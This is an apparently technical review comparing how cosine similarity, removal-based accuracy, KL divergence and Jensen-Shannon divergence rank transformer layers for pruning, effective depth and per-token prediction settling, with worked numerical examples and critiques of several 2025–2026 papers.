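Hinostroza and colleagues prove that no cosine score is low enough to guarantee that a layer is safe to remove. For any set of distinct labelled inputs and any $\epsilon > 0$, they construct a transformer with perfect accuracy whose lowest-scoring layer has a cosine score of $\epsilon$, and removing that layer reduces accuracy to zero.

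A simpler version of the proof needs only three dimensions and three layers. The output head predicts class 0 if the first coordinate is larger than the second, and class 1 if the second is larger. The third coordinate has no effect on the prediction. The correct answer is always class 0. The table shows the residual stream through the layers, with 1 and 10 as example values for the small and large numbers in the proof.

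| Step | Stream | One minus cosine | Stream without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1 adds 10 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 | (0, 1, 10) |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 | |
| Layer 3 adds ten times the first coordinate to itself and takes 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 | (0, 1, 0) |

The intact model ends with 11 for class 0 and 1 for class 1, so it chooses class 0. Without layer 2, the first coordinate is zero at layer 3, so layer 3 has nothing to multiply and the model chooses class 1. Replacing 10 with a large enough number makes layer 2's score arbitrarily small.

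The construction depends on a later layer amplifying the small change, and on the other layers getting high scores by making large changes in a direction that doesn't affect the output. Layer 1 has the highest score, but without it the stream would end at (11, 1, −10) and the answer would still be right. Cosine similarity therefore ranks layer 1 above the layer that makes the small change, even though the latter matters more.

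A proof like this shows only that the problem can occur. Hinostroza and colleagues think that both conditions arise naturally in trained models, and they interpret OLMo's layer 16 as a case of amplification. This interpretation is plausible, and one could test it by measuring how the gap between the intact stream and the stream without layer 16 grows with depth. Timkey and van Schijndel provide independent support for the other condition. They found that the coordinates dominating cosine similarity in GPT-2 and XLNet hardly affected those models' predictions.

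### Whether the same layers matter for every task

He et al. mapped each layer's cosine score on several datasets, found that the maps looked much the same, and concluded that some layers are unimportant whatever the task. Hinostroza et al. also found similar cosine scores across datasets in Mistral and OLMo, but the effect of removing a layer on accuracy differed greatly between datasets. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, and by about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and reduced it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%.

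In a statistical test with both scores on a common scale, the accuracy score varied significantly more between datasets than the cosine score did in all three models. This evidence is weaker than the tiny p-values suggest. Accuracy on a limited number of examples is noisier than a cosine averaged over a great many tokens, so it would vary somewhat more even if each layer mattered equally for every task.

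Better evidence comes from choosing layers on one task and testing the pruned model on another. Hinostroza and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B, removing a quarter of the model each time. When they chose the layers using MMLU's training questions, the model scored 63.0% on MMLU. When they chose them using PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it scored 79.1% on PIQA but only 27.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Noise in the scores could hardly produce a gap this large on separate test questions. However, some layers seem dispensable for several tasks. Removing layers chosen on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, left the model with 73.6% on HellaSwag, slightly more than the 71.5% it scored when the layers were chosen on HellaSwag itself.

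### Whether reasoning needs every layer

The other conclusion that changes with the measure concerns HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. When Gromov and colleagues pruned Llama-2-70B, MMLU accuracy stayed flat at first, but accuracy on HellaSwag and on the mathematics questions of GSM8K fell with any amount of pruning. They took this as initial evidence that the deeper layers are needed for reasoning and matter less for recalling facts.

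Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B and saw a similar pattern with the original cosine method. When they instead removed the layers with the lowest accuracy scores, the model kept over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers gone, compared with 78.9% for the intact model. On GSM8K, it lost little accuracy after two removals. So the model doesn't need every layer for HellaSwag, and the original conclusion about GSM8K is weaker but not overturned.

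The two studies also removed layers differently. Gromov and colleagues removed one consecutive block, whereas Hinostroza and colleagues removed one layer at a time and recomputed the scores after each removal. When they used cosine in the same step-by-step way, accuracy on HellaSwag declined less abruptly. With a quarter of the model removed, accuracy was 69.5% with cosine and 71.5% with the accuracy score.

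The gap on HellaSwag is the smallest among the eight tasks tested. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the score was 66.3% when the layers to remove were chosen by cosine similarity and 84.0% when they were chosen by the effect on accuracy. On MMLU, the scores were 44.1% and 63.0%. The choice of measure therefore mattered far more on MMLU, the example of a task that survives pruning, than on HellaSwag.

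### What removal measures

Removal has a built-in advantage in these comparisons because the accuracy score uses labelled answers from the task it is predicting, while cosine uses no labels. The table shows how much this matters, using the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B on the eight tasks after a quarter of the model is removed. The intact model averages 70.0%.

| Data for choosing the layers | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine |
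|---|---|---|
| Each task's own training set | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| A mixture from all eight training sets | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| General web text | 50.2% | 59.7% |

With general web text, where accuracy means predicting the next token, the ranking reverses and cosine is clearly better. Hinostroza and colleagues also tried choosing layers by how much perplexity rose after removal, and by the divergence between the output distributions with and without the layer. On each task's own training data, these methods averaged 54.9% and 57.4%, both below cosine. A removal test evidently works well only if it measures the kind of performance the researcher cares about.

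Measuring the effect of removal also takes more compute. Cosine similarity can be calculated for all layers in one pass through the data, but removal requires a separate pass for each layer. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of Llama-3-70B by their method would take between one and eight and a half days on two high-end GPUs, depending on the dataset.

#### Layers that depend on each other

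Scores from removing layers one at a time can also be misleading. If two layers supply the same information, removing either one doesn't lower accuracy, so both score zero, but removing both destroys the information. Hinostroza and colleagues removed the eight Mistral layers with the lowest accuracy-based scores on MathInstruct all at once, and accuracy fell to 0.22. When they instead recomputed the scores after every removal, they removed a different set of eight, and accuracy was 0.44. Layer 17 went from moderately to highly relevant once some later layers were gone.

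Even the step-by-step method may not find the best set, because a layer that seems important now might be the right one to remove later. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight layers out of 32, far too many to test. A layer's accuracy score therefore applies only to that layer in a particular model with all its other layers in place, and it doesn't measure how many layers the model could lose.

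#### Damage that fine-tuning repairs

Deleting a layer harms a model by removing the layer's computation and by giving later layers inputs unlike those they had in training. Healing, a small amount of fine-tuning after the deletion, can help separate these effects because it might fix mismatched inputs more easily than it could replace a lost computation. Gromov and colleagues found that simply deleting the deepest layers, apart from the last, did badly before healing but nearly as well as their cosine method afterwards. They concluded that healing mainly repairs the mismatch.

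Hinostroza and colleagues healed Llama-3-8B after removing a quarter or half of it. The table averages their results over the eight tasks.

| Layers chosen by | 25% removed | 25% removed, healed | 50% removed | 50% removed, healed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 73.2% | 50.5% | 60.9% |
| Cosine | 59.5% | 72.6% | 34.8% | 53.6% |
| Random | 37.5% | 62.7% | 29.6% | 46.9% |

At 25%, healing removes nearly all of the difference between accuracy and cosine. At 50%, a gap of about seven points remains. Cosine also stays well ahead of random choice after healing, so it does carry real information about which layers a model can spare, although a random choice can hit the first layers, which cosine protects. (The unhealed random results look unreliable, since 29.6% is below the 34% that guessing would give.)

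These results don't cleanly separate mismatch from lost computation, because the researchers fine-tuned on each task's own training set. Some of the healed models scored higher than the intact one, so they must have learned more about the tasks as well as recovering from the deletion. A better test of which layers do work that the rest of the model can't easily take over would be to heal on general text, as Gromov and colleagues did, and then compare cosine similarity with accuracy.

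## Cosine similarity against KL divergence on how much depth is used

Deleting a layer tests whether a model can do without it, but not what the layer normally does. To find out what late layers do, Csordás and colleagues combined layer skipping with a cosine measure and predictions decoded from each layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the results of all three change near the middle of the network. Later studies of other models found the change at quite different depths, depending on the measure.

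### Two different cosines

Pruning studies take the cosine between the residual stream before a layer and the stream after it. Csordás and colleagues instead take the cosine between the layer's update, $u_l = a_l + m_l$, and the stream $h_l$ to which the layer adds it. I will call this the contribution cosine, $c$. If the update is $r$ times as long as the stream, the cosine between neighbouring states is

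$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}$$

For an update a fifth as long as the stream, the results are as follows.

| Contribution cosine | Cosine between states | Length of stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.980 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.981 | 1.02 |
| +0.3 | 0.984 | 1.08 |

The cosine between states barely distinguishes a layer that partly cancels the residual stream from one that reinforces it. In Llama 3.1 70B, that cosine is very high for all neighbouring layers and often close to 1, while the contribution cosine varies a lot with depth.

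Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative contribution cosine as erasing, a positive one as reinforcing, and zero as writing a new feature. They note that this works less well if features aren't orthogonal, and that new features don't show up when a layer writes and erases at the same time. The second problem is serious because at a contribution cosine of −0.3, 91% of the update's squared length is still orthogonal to the residual stream, so "erasing" describes only a small part of what the layer adds.

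### The change around mid-depth

In Llama 3.1 70B, the contribution cosine starts near zero, is mostly positive for a while, and then is negative until the middle of the model. The updates' relative size drops at mid-depth, most sharply for attention, and the updates grow again in the last few layers.

Relative size should decline somewhat with depth. Before training, every sublayer's output has the same expected length, while the stream keeps growing. Later layers could learn larger weights to compensate, but most models use weight decay, which discourages this. This explains a gradual decline better than a sharp drop in the middle.

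At about the same depth, the KL divergence between the logit-lens distribution and the final one starts to fall, and the overlap between their five most likely tokens starts to rise sharply. Skipping layers beyond this depth also has little effect on later tokens, so Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the current prediction. They consider this wasteful because most practical uses of a model depend only on its top few tokens.

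The agreement between the contribution cosine and the KL divergence is better evidence than it may seem, because the arithmetic doesn't force the cosine to change sign where the KL divergence starts to fall. The cosine's sign depends on the part of the update that lies along the stream. Adding that part alone would change only the stream's length, which the final normalisation removes before decoding. The skipping experiment uses neither measure and also supports a real change near the middle of this model, so the evidence for that change is fairly convincing. The claim that the later layers only refine a prediction depends more heavily on the logit lens.

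The contribution cosine follows a similar curve in all the Llama and Qwen models that Csordás and colleagues tested, but Qwen 3 32B, unlike the others, seems to use all its layers, with the early ones contributing less than the late ones. Its early layers hardly build on each other's results from previous tokens, and the model starts to combine information from those tokens only around layer 40. A sign change in the contribution cosine is therefore not enough to show that a model underuses its second half.

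### Does the transition move with model size?

If a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers, the transition should stay at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues found some evidence for this, though only in one pair of models. They trained linear maps to predict each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of the separately trained 1.5B model, and layers at the same relative depth generally matched best.

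Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the transition in twelve Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define "effective depth" in three ways:

- **Contribution cosine:** the point where the cosine, averaged over attention, MLP and whole-layer updates, turns from negative to positive.
- **KL divergence:** the layer where the logit lens's divergence from the final distribution drops below half its maximum.
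- **Top-5 overlap:** the first layer where the logit lens's five most likely tokens have an overlap of more than 0.3 with the final five.

None of these is related to the CKA-based effective depth of Gahtan and colleagues, which averages a whole heatmap. The table gives the transition as a share of total depth. The three numbers in each cell are for HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 (problems from a high-school mathematics contest). "R1" models are versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning.

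| Model | Layers | Contribution cosine | KL divergence | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B R1 | 28 | 0.64, 0.61, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.07, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.89 |
| 1.5B Instruct | 28 | 0.61, 0.75, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.82, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 |
| 1.5B Math | 28 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.75, 0.82, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 |
| 7B R1 | 28 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.89 |
| 7B Instruct | 28 | 0.64, 0.75, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |
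| 7B Math | 28 | 0.61, 0.43, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 |
| 14B R1 | 48 | 0.56, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.83, 0.88 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 |
| 14B Instruct | 48 | 0.58, 0.69, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |
| 14B base | 48 | 0.58, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |
| 32B R1 | 64 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.73 | 0.92, 0.88, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.92, 0.92 |
| 32B Instruct | 64 | 0.69, 0.73, 0.69 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.95 |
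| 32B base | 64 | 0.69, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues describe the share as remarkably stable by cosine, with a mild upward trend in larger models by KL divergence and overlap. Averaging the models and datasets at each size makes this contrast look doubtful. (I left out the 0.07, an obvious outlier.)

| Size | Layers | Contribution cosine | KL divergence | Top-5 overlap |
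|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Most of the rise in the KL and overlap columns comes between the 1.5B and 7B models, which both have 28 layers, so extra depth cannot be the cause. From 7B to 32B, the number of layers more than doubles, and the share rises by 0.09 under cosine similarity but only 0.03 under each of the decoded measures. The share also varies a lot at a fixed size. Among the 7B models on GSM8K, it ranges from 0.43 to 0.75 under cosine similarity, so I would not put much weight on any trend with size.

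The difference in level between the measures is much larger and more consistent. For the 32B base model on GSM8K, 17 of the 64 layers come after the transition by cosine, six by KL divergence and four by overlap. If all layers after the transition count as refinement, the model uses 27%, 9% or 6% of its depth for refinement, depending on the measure. These results don't contradict the earlier Llama results, because Csordás and colleagues looked at where the KL divergence starts to fall, while Hu and colleagues recorded where it had fallen halfway.

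The low overlap makes "refine" a questionable description. An overlap of 0.3 means sharing 1.5 of the five tokens on average, and the larger models pass that level only about 95% of the way through their layers. If the logit lens decodes these layers correctly, the last few layers replace most of the leading candidates, which is too big a change to call refinement. Otherwise, the earlier layers already hold something close to the final answer and the lens decodes them incorrectly.

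Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens versions of the thresholds are somewhat unstable. The half-maximum threshold depends on the highest point of the curve, so a brief early spike could put the transition at the very start of the network. Such a spike may have produced the 0.07.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that neither harder tasks nor training for long chains of reasoning makes a model use more of its depth. On GSM8K, the transition measured by cosine similarity comes two to four layers earlier in the R1 model than in the Instruct model at every size. Csordás and colleagues similarly found, by skipping layers, that the average depth of the layers that mattered for later tokens didn't increase with the difficulty of a mathematics problem or the number of steps in a question.

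### Protein models and the top prediction

Protein language models are transformers trained on sequences of amino acids instead of words. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) examines 26 of them from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, and others fill in hidden ones. The researchers used a tuned lens to decode a distribution at every layer, then measured the KL divergence between it and the final distribution and how often the two had the same top choice.

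In many of these models, the top prediction in early layers already matches the final one fairly often, and agreement stays steady through much of the network. The KL divergence changes little at first and falls mainly in later layers. Siji and colleagues conclude that the top prediction is often fixed well before the end, while later layers adjust the model's confidence. The widely used ESM2 family is a partial exception. Its top predictions in early layers match the final ones less often, and in the larger versions agreement rises most near the end.

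Top-choice agreement and KL divergence can give different results for the same decoded output. Suppose the final distribution gives one of 20 amino acids a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, while an early layer gives the same amino acid only 0.2, again with the rest split evenly. The top choice already agrees, but the KL divergence is 1.15 nats, about half of the 2.38 nats that a uniform distribution would give. Conversely, if the final probabilities of two amino acids are 0.51 and 0.49 and an earlier layer swaps them, the top choice disagrees although the KL divergence is below 0.001 nats.

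High early agreement may also partly reflect the small number of possible choices. There are only about 20 amino acids, so a readout that ignores the context and always picks a common one would sometimes match the final choice. Comparing the early layers with such a readout would show how much of the agreement depends on the particular protein.

In the Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, the overlap threshold never comes before the KL threshold. This is probably because Qwen has a far larger vocabulary, and because Hu and colleagues require overlap among five tokens instead of agreement on one and use the uncorrected logit lens. So we cannot assume that a model's top-ranked tokens generally settle before its probabilities.

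Siji and colleagues also tested how well each layer's output ranked mutations in ProteinGym, a collection of 217 experiments on how mutations affect proteins. In the larger ProGen2 models, performance changed little after roughly the first half of the layers, although the KL divergence fell mainly later. Much of the late change in the output distribution therefore makes little practical difference for this task. ESM3 again differed, improving little until after the first 60% of its layers.

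### Is late convergence an artefact of the output head?

The contribution cosine and the skipping experiments don't use the output head, so a poor fit between the head and the early layers cannot explain the mid-depth change in Llama 3.1 70B. That poor fit could explain part of the much later transitions that Hu and colleagues found with KL divergence and overlap.

The tuned lens gives a different curve for some language models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) applied it to Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, which both have 32 layers. In both, the KL divergence spiked early and then fell smoothly until it converged. When Belrose and colleagues decoded a passage with the logit lens, they got no interpretable predictions from most of GPT-Neo-2.7B's layers. So at least in this model, much of the apparent delay seems to come from the readout.

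*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* found that the tuned lens's KL divergence increased in the final layers of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. A lens should have less to correct near the output, so the increase may come from imperfect training of the lens. The study also found higher KL divergence in the early layers of models with tied embeddings, which use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. Qwen3-4B has tied embeddings and Qwen3-8B does not, so a comparison between model sizes can also be a comparison between tied and untied models.

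Two other checks concern differences in convergence depth, not how late convergence happens. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and has to predict D. Measured with the logit lens, average convergence depth ranged from 73% to 80% of the network across the models. They then compared rare tokens with very common ones. The gap in convergence depth between the two groups was 0.73 to 1.25 times as large with a tuned lens as with the logit lens.

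The frequency gap therefore isn't just an artefact of the logit lens. But the ratio is weak evidence of whether predictions really converge as late as the logit lens indicates. If the logit lens made rare and common tokens both appear to converge five layers too late, the gap would stay the same and every convergence depth would still be wrong.

*The Convergence Gap* (2026) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions in six families. The instruction-tuned models stayed further from their final predictions in late layers, even among tokens matched on the confidence and entropy of the final prediction. The average difference in KL divergence was 0.43 nats with the logit lens and 0.76 with the tuned lens. A poor fit between the output head and the late layers is unlikely to be the main cause, because the tuned lens corrects for it and still showed a larger difference.

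The half-maximum rule could easily miss such a difference. If instruction tuning doubled the KL divergence at every layer, the curve would still reach half its maximum at the same layer. In the 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models, the transition measured by KL divergence differs by at most one layer between the base and Instruct versions.

The protein results are the best evidence here that late convergence can remain after the correction, because in many of those models the KL divergence falls mainly in the late layers even with a tuned lens. For language models, the answer is probably mixed. Neither Csordás and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues used a tuned lens. Repeating the half-maximum calculation with a tuned lens on the same Qwen2.5 models would test this directly.

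#### When the uncorrected lens is the right one

When the tuned lens dates a prediction to an earlier layer than the logit lens does, its estimate is not necessarily better. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested both lenses for choosing the layer at which to steer, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change the model's output. The researchers found the best of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers by trying them all. The logit lens picked that layer or one nearly as good in four of five groups of tasks, while the tuned lens did so in only one.

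For analogies, the logit lens identified layer 24, where steering had the largest effect. The tuned lens identified layer 21, where steering had only 8% of that effect. A tuned lens can detect information before it is in a form that the output head can use. This is an advantage for studying when a model has computed something. But a researcher who wants to stop the model early, or to change its output directly, needs to know when the model's own output head can use the information in a layer.

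### Cosine and KL divergence without a lens

Cosine similarity and KL divergence can disagree even at the last layer, where the model normally applies its output head, so decoding early layers isn't the only cause of their disagreement. In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) recorded final states for 1,024 passages of web text in each of six language models. For pairs of passages, they compared the cosine distance between the final states with the KL divergence between the next-token distributions.

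The correlation between cosine distance and KL divergence ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a linear fit would explain 6% to 40% of the variation in KL divergence. These pairs come from different texts rather than different layers, and states for different texts are usually much further apart than states at neighbouring layers. Still, the result shows that cosine is a poor substitute for KL divergence even when the readout works correctly.

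Mudarisov and colleagues also followed each passage through the network and measured its distance to its own final state. In the intermediate layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the direction could move closer to the final one while the Euclidean distance stayed nearly constant. If the stream is $s$ times as long as its final state, and the cosine between them is $c$, the squared distance relative to the final length is

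$$s^2 + 1 - 2sc$$

This equals 1 both when $s = 0.2$ and $c = 0.1$ and when $s = 0.8$ and $c = 0.4$. From the first case to the second, the stream turns towards its final direction, which would reduce the distance, but it also grows longer, which cancels the reduction.

They then counted how many of the other 1,023 final states were closer to the current state than its own final state was. In a simplified model with random directions in $D$ dimensions, the expected share of closer states is about $1 - \Phi(\sqrt{D}\,a)$, where $a$ is the cosine between the current state and its own final state, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 dimensions, a cosine of 0.03 leaves about 175 closer states, and a cosine of 0.1 leaves fewer than one. A small, gradual turn toward the final state can therefore cause a sudden drop in a rank-based count. Top-5 overlap also depends on a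 ranking, so it can rise sharply even if the layers at that depth do nothing abruptly different.

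## Jensen-Shannon divergence, KL divergence and cosine on when a prediction settles

Hu and colleagues gave each model one transition depth per dataset, but a prediction can settle at a different layer for each token. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the layer at which each token's prediction settles to estimate how much effort a model puts into a written chain of reasoning. The method uses JSD, but an appendix tests KL divergence and cosine similarity in its place, with the rest of the method unchanged. With KL divergence, one of the two correlations between estimated effort and accuracy turns negative.

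### A settling depth for every token

The method has five steps:

1. Use the logit lens to get a next-token distribution at every layer.
2. Compute the JSD between each of these distributions and the final one.
3. At each layer, keep the smallest JSD seen so far.
4. Find the first layer where this running minimum is 0.5 or less. This is the token's settling depth.
5. Call the token "deep-thinking" if its settling depth falls in roughly the last 15% of the layers.

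The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a response's tokens that are deep-thinking. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, has 36 layers, so the cut-off is 0.85 × 36 = 30.6, rounded up to layer 31. A token from this model is therefore deep-thinking if none of the first 30 layers comes within 0.5 of the final distribution.

In an answer to a graduate-level science question, Chen and colleagues found that predictions of words such as "and" and "is" often settled in early layers, while predictions of the answer and of tokens after "+" or "=" settled in late layers. The answer "13" settled in earlier layers once it had already appeared in the text, perhaps because the model could then copy it.

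Using the running minimum of the JSD doesn't make the settling criterion stricter, as it is meant to, because the running minimum first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the JSD. If the JSD at four successive layers is 0.9, 0.45, 0.8 and 0.3, the token is counted as settling at the second layer, even though the distribution at the third is again far from the final one.

In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) required the JSD to stay below the threshold at all later layers, which would put the settling depth in this example at the fourth layer. They kept the threshold of 0.5 and the 85% cut-off, and tested three smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Between 46% and 76% of tokens then counted as deep-thinking, and most of these were spaces, punctuation and function words. In the two GPT-OSS-120B responses that Chen and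 colleagues print, the shares are 13.9% and 19.0%.

The stricter rule can only raise the share, but it may not explain the whole gap because the models and tasks also differ. The decoding may differ too. Yauw and colleagues apply the model's final normalisation before the output head, whereas the formula in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* omits it, though the code may apply it. Without normalisation, a hidden state with a larger norm gives a sharper distribution, so the settling depth would partly depend on the norm of the residual stream. Both papers use an uncorrected logit lens, which can also make a token appear to settle late.

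The share of deep-thinking tokens is hard to use as evidence when most tokens qualify. Yauw and colleagues found that, on average, 82% of the tokens whose final vectors share an unusually large amount of information with the correct answer were deep-thinking. They call this decisive evidence that such tokens need deep computation. But if 46–76% of all tokens are deep-thinking, a random selection of tokens would contain about the same share. For the Llama model on programming problems, 63% of the high-information tokens were deep-thinking, which is within that range.

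### Swapping the measure

Chen and colleagues compared the three measures on GPT-OSS-120B at its medium reasoning setting, using two mathematics contests, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Their standard protocol is to sample 25 responses to each question, sort them into five equal groups by deep-thinking ratio, and compute each group's average accuracy. The table shows the correlation between ratio and accuracy across the five groups.

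| Measure | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.633 | 0.172 |
| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |

Chen and colleagues treat these results as a reason to use JSD. Taken at face value, the results mean that a researcher who applied the same method to the same model on AIME, but with KL divergence, would have concluded that correct responses contain fewer deep-thinking tokens.

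### What a threshold of 0.5 requires

Chen and colleagues say they applied "the same configurations" for KL divergence and cosine, apparently including the threshold of 0.5. But 0.5 means something different for each measure.

The difference is easiest to calculate when the final layer is certain of one token. If an earlier layer gives that token probability $q$, then

$$D_{KL} = -\ln q, \qquad \text{JSD} = \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1+q)\ln(1+q) - q\ln q\right]$$

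in nats, however the layer spreads the remaining probability. Setting each expression to 0.5 gives the probability at which the layer counts as settled:

- **JSD in nats:** 0.12
- **JSD in bits:** 0.29
- **KL divergence in nats:** 0.61
- **KL divergence in bits:** 0.71

The choice of measure can decide whether a token counts as deep-thinking. In the following made-up example, the final layer of a 36-layer model gives a token probability 1, but every layer before layer 28 gives it less than 0.05.

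| Layer | Probability of the token | JSD (nats) | JSD (bits) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 3.00 |
| 29 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.90 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| 31 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The token settles at layer 29 when measured by JSD in nats, layer 30 by JSD in bits and layer 32 by KL divergence in nats. The deep range starts at layer 31, so the token counts as a deep-thinking token only under KL divergence.

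#### Nats or bits

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* doesn't say which logarithm its JSD uses, but one of its experiments rules out nats. Chen and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. In nats, JSD never exceeds 0.69, so with a threshold of 0.75 every token would settle at the first layer and every response would have a ratio of zero. They report a positive trend with accuracy at 0.75, which requires ratios that vary. The JSD is therefore almost certainly in bits. (Some software returns the square root of the JSD, which can reach 0.83 in nats, but the paper's formula has no square root.)

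If the final layer puts all its probability on one token, Jensen-Shannon thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 bits correspond to an earlier layer giving that token a probability of 0.58, 0.29 and 0.10. On GPT-OSS-20B, the 0.25 threshold gave a flatter trend with accuracy than the other two. A KL threshold of 0.5 nats corresponds to a probability of 0.61, close to the 0.58 of that least successful setting, so KL divergence may have done badly because of its threshold. This is only suggestive, since the threshold experiment used a smaller model and science questions.

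When the final layer puts all its probability on one token, a KL threshold of 1.22 nats matches a JSD threshold of 0.5 bits, but no single KL threshold matches it for all tokens. Suppose the final layer splits its probability evenly between two tokens, while an earlier layer gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The KL divergence is 1.27 nats, just above the matched threshold, but the JSD is only 0.26 bits, well below 0.5. The KL divergence is high because the earlier layer gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the final layer.

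#### The same number as an angle

Chen and colleagues apply cosine similarity directly to hidden states and define the distance as one minus the cosine. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which has no fixed relation to any probability.

In the idealised network where no layer repeats another, the cosine with the last layer reaches 0.5 at layer 9 of 36. Every token would settle a quarter of the way through, and the deep-thinking ratio would be zero. If the updates are orthogonal but differ in length, a token is deep-thinking only if its residual stream more than doubles in length between layers 30 and 36. The cosine version could therefore largely measure how fast the stream grows near the end.

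Hidden states can still carry a signal about settling when researchers design the measure for them. *GDTR*, by Cho, Kang and colleagues, defines settling depth for Evo 2 7B, a model trained on DNA, as the first layer where a token's representation stabilises relative to the normalised final state. Splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin genetic transcripts, settled about two layers earlier than the surrounding kinds of sequence. The effect was modest, at 0.43 standard deviations. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a random splice site would settle before a random site from the other group about 62% of the time.

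To compare the three measures more fairly, the researchers could set each threshold so that the same share of tokens counts as deep-thinking, then correlate the ratios with accuracy. They would need no new responses, only different thresholds for the distances they had already computed.

### Whether KL divergence becomes too small

Chen and colleagues suggest another reason for KL's erratic results. They say that early layers tend to spread their probability over many tokens that later layers almost rule out, which can make KL divergence "artificially small".

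The stated KL divergence puts the final distribution first, so it is large when an early layer is much less certain than the final layer. For example, if the final layer is certain of one token and an early layer spreads its probability evenly over 200,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-OSS's vocabulary, the KL divergence is $\ln 200{,}000 = 12.2$ nats, more than 24 times the threshold.

A general argument rules out the explanation for any pair of distributions. The average $M$ in the definition of JSD is the distribution $R$ that makes $\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,R) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$ as small as possible. Choosing $R = Q$ instead can't give a smaller value, so

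$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

KL divergence is therefore always at least twice the JSD in the same units. By symmetry, this also holds with the two distributions swapped, so the explanation fails for either direction of KL. Even with KL in nats and JSD in bits, KL is at least 1.39 times as large. Any layer within 0.5 of the final distribution by KL is also within 0.5 by JSD, so a token can never settle earlier by KL than by JSD. If the recorded KL values were small, the code must have computed something other than the stated formula.

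KL divergence's lack of an upper limit also matters little here, though it is usually a good reason to distrust the measure. The method only checks whether a value is above or below 0.5, so a token with a KL divergence of 35 nats counts the same as one with 0.6. The two remaining differences are that KL sets a stricter standard for settling and penalises missing probability more than excess probability. Either could change which responses have the highest ratios.

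### How much five groups can show

The differences in the table may be partly due to chance, because each correlation is based on five points. With five independent points and no true relationship, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 in size to reach the usual 5% significance level. Of the six values, only JSD's 0.895 on HMMT exceeds that threshold. KL's −0.698 on AIME has a p-value of about 0.19, and the 95% confidence interval for cosine's 0.633 runs from about −0.56 to 0.97, which includes JSD's score.

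Chen and colleagues average their main statistics over 30 random seeds, which should make them steadier than a single calculation with five points. Some noise evidently remains, since the main results table gives JSD correlations of 0.862 and 0.941 for the same model and contests, instead of 0.869 and 0.895.

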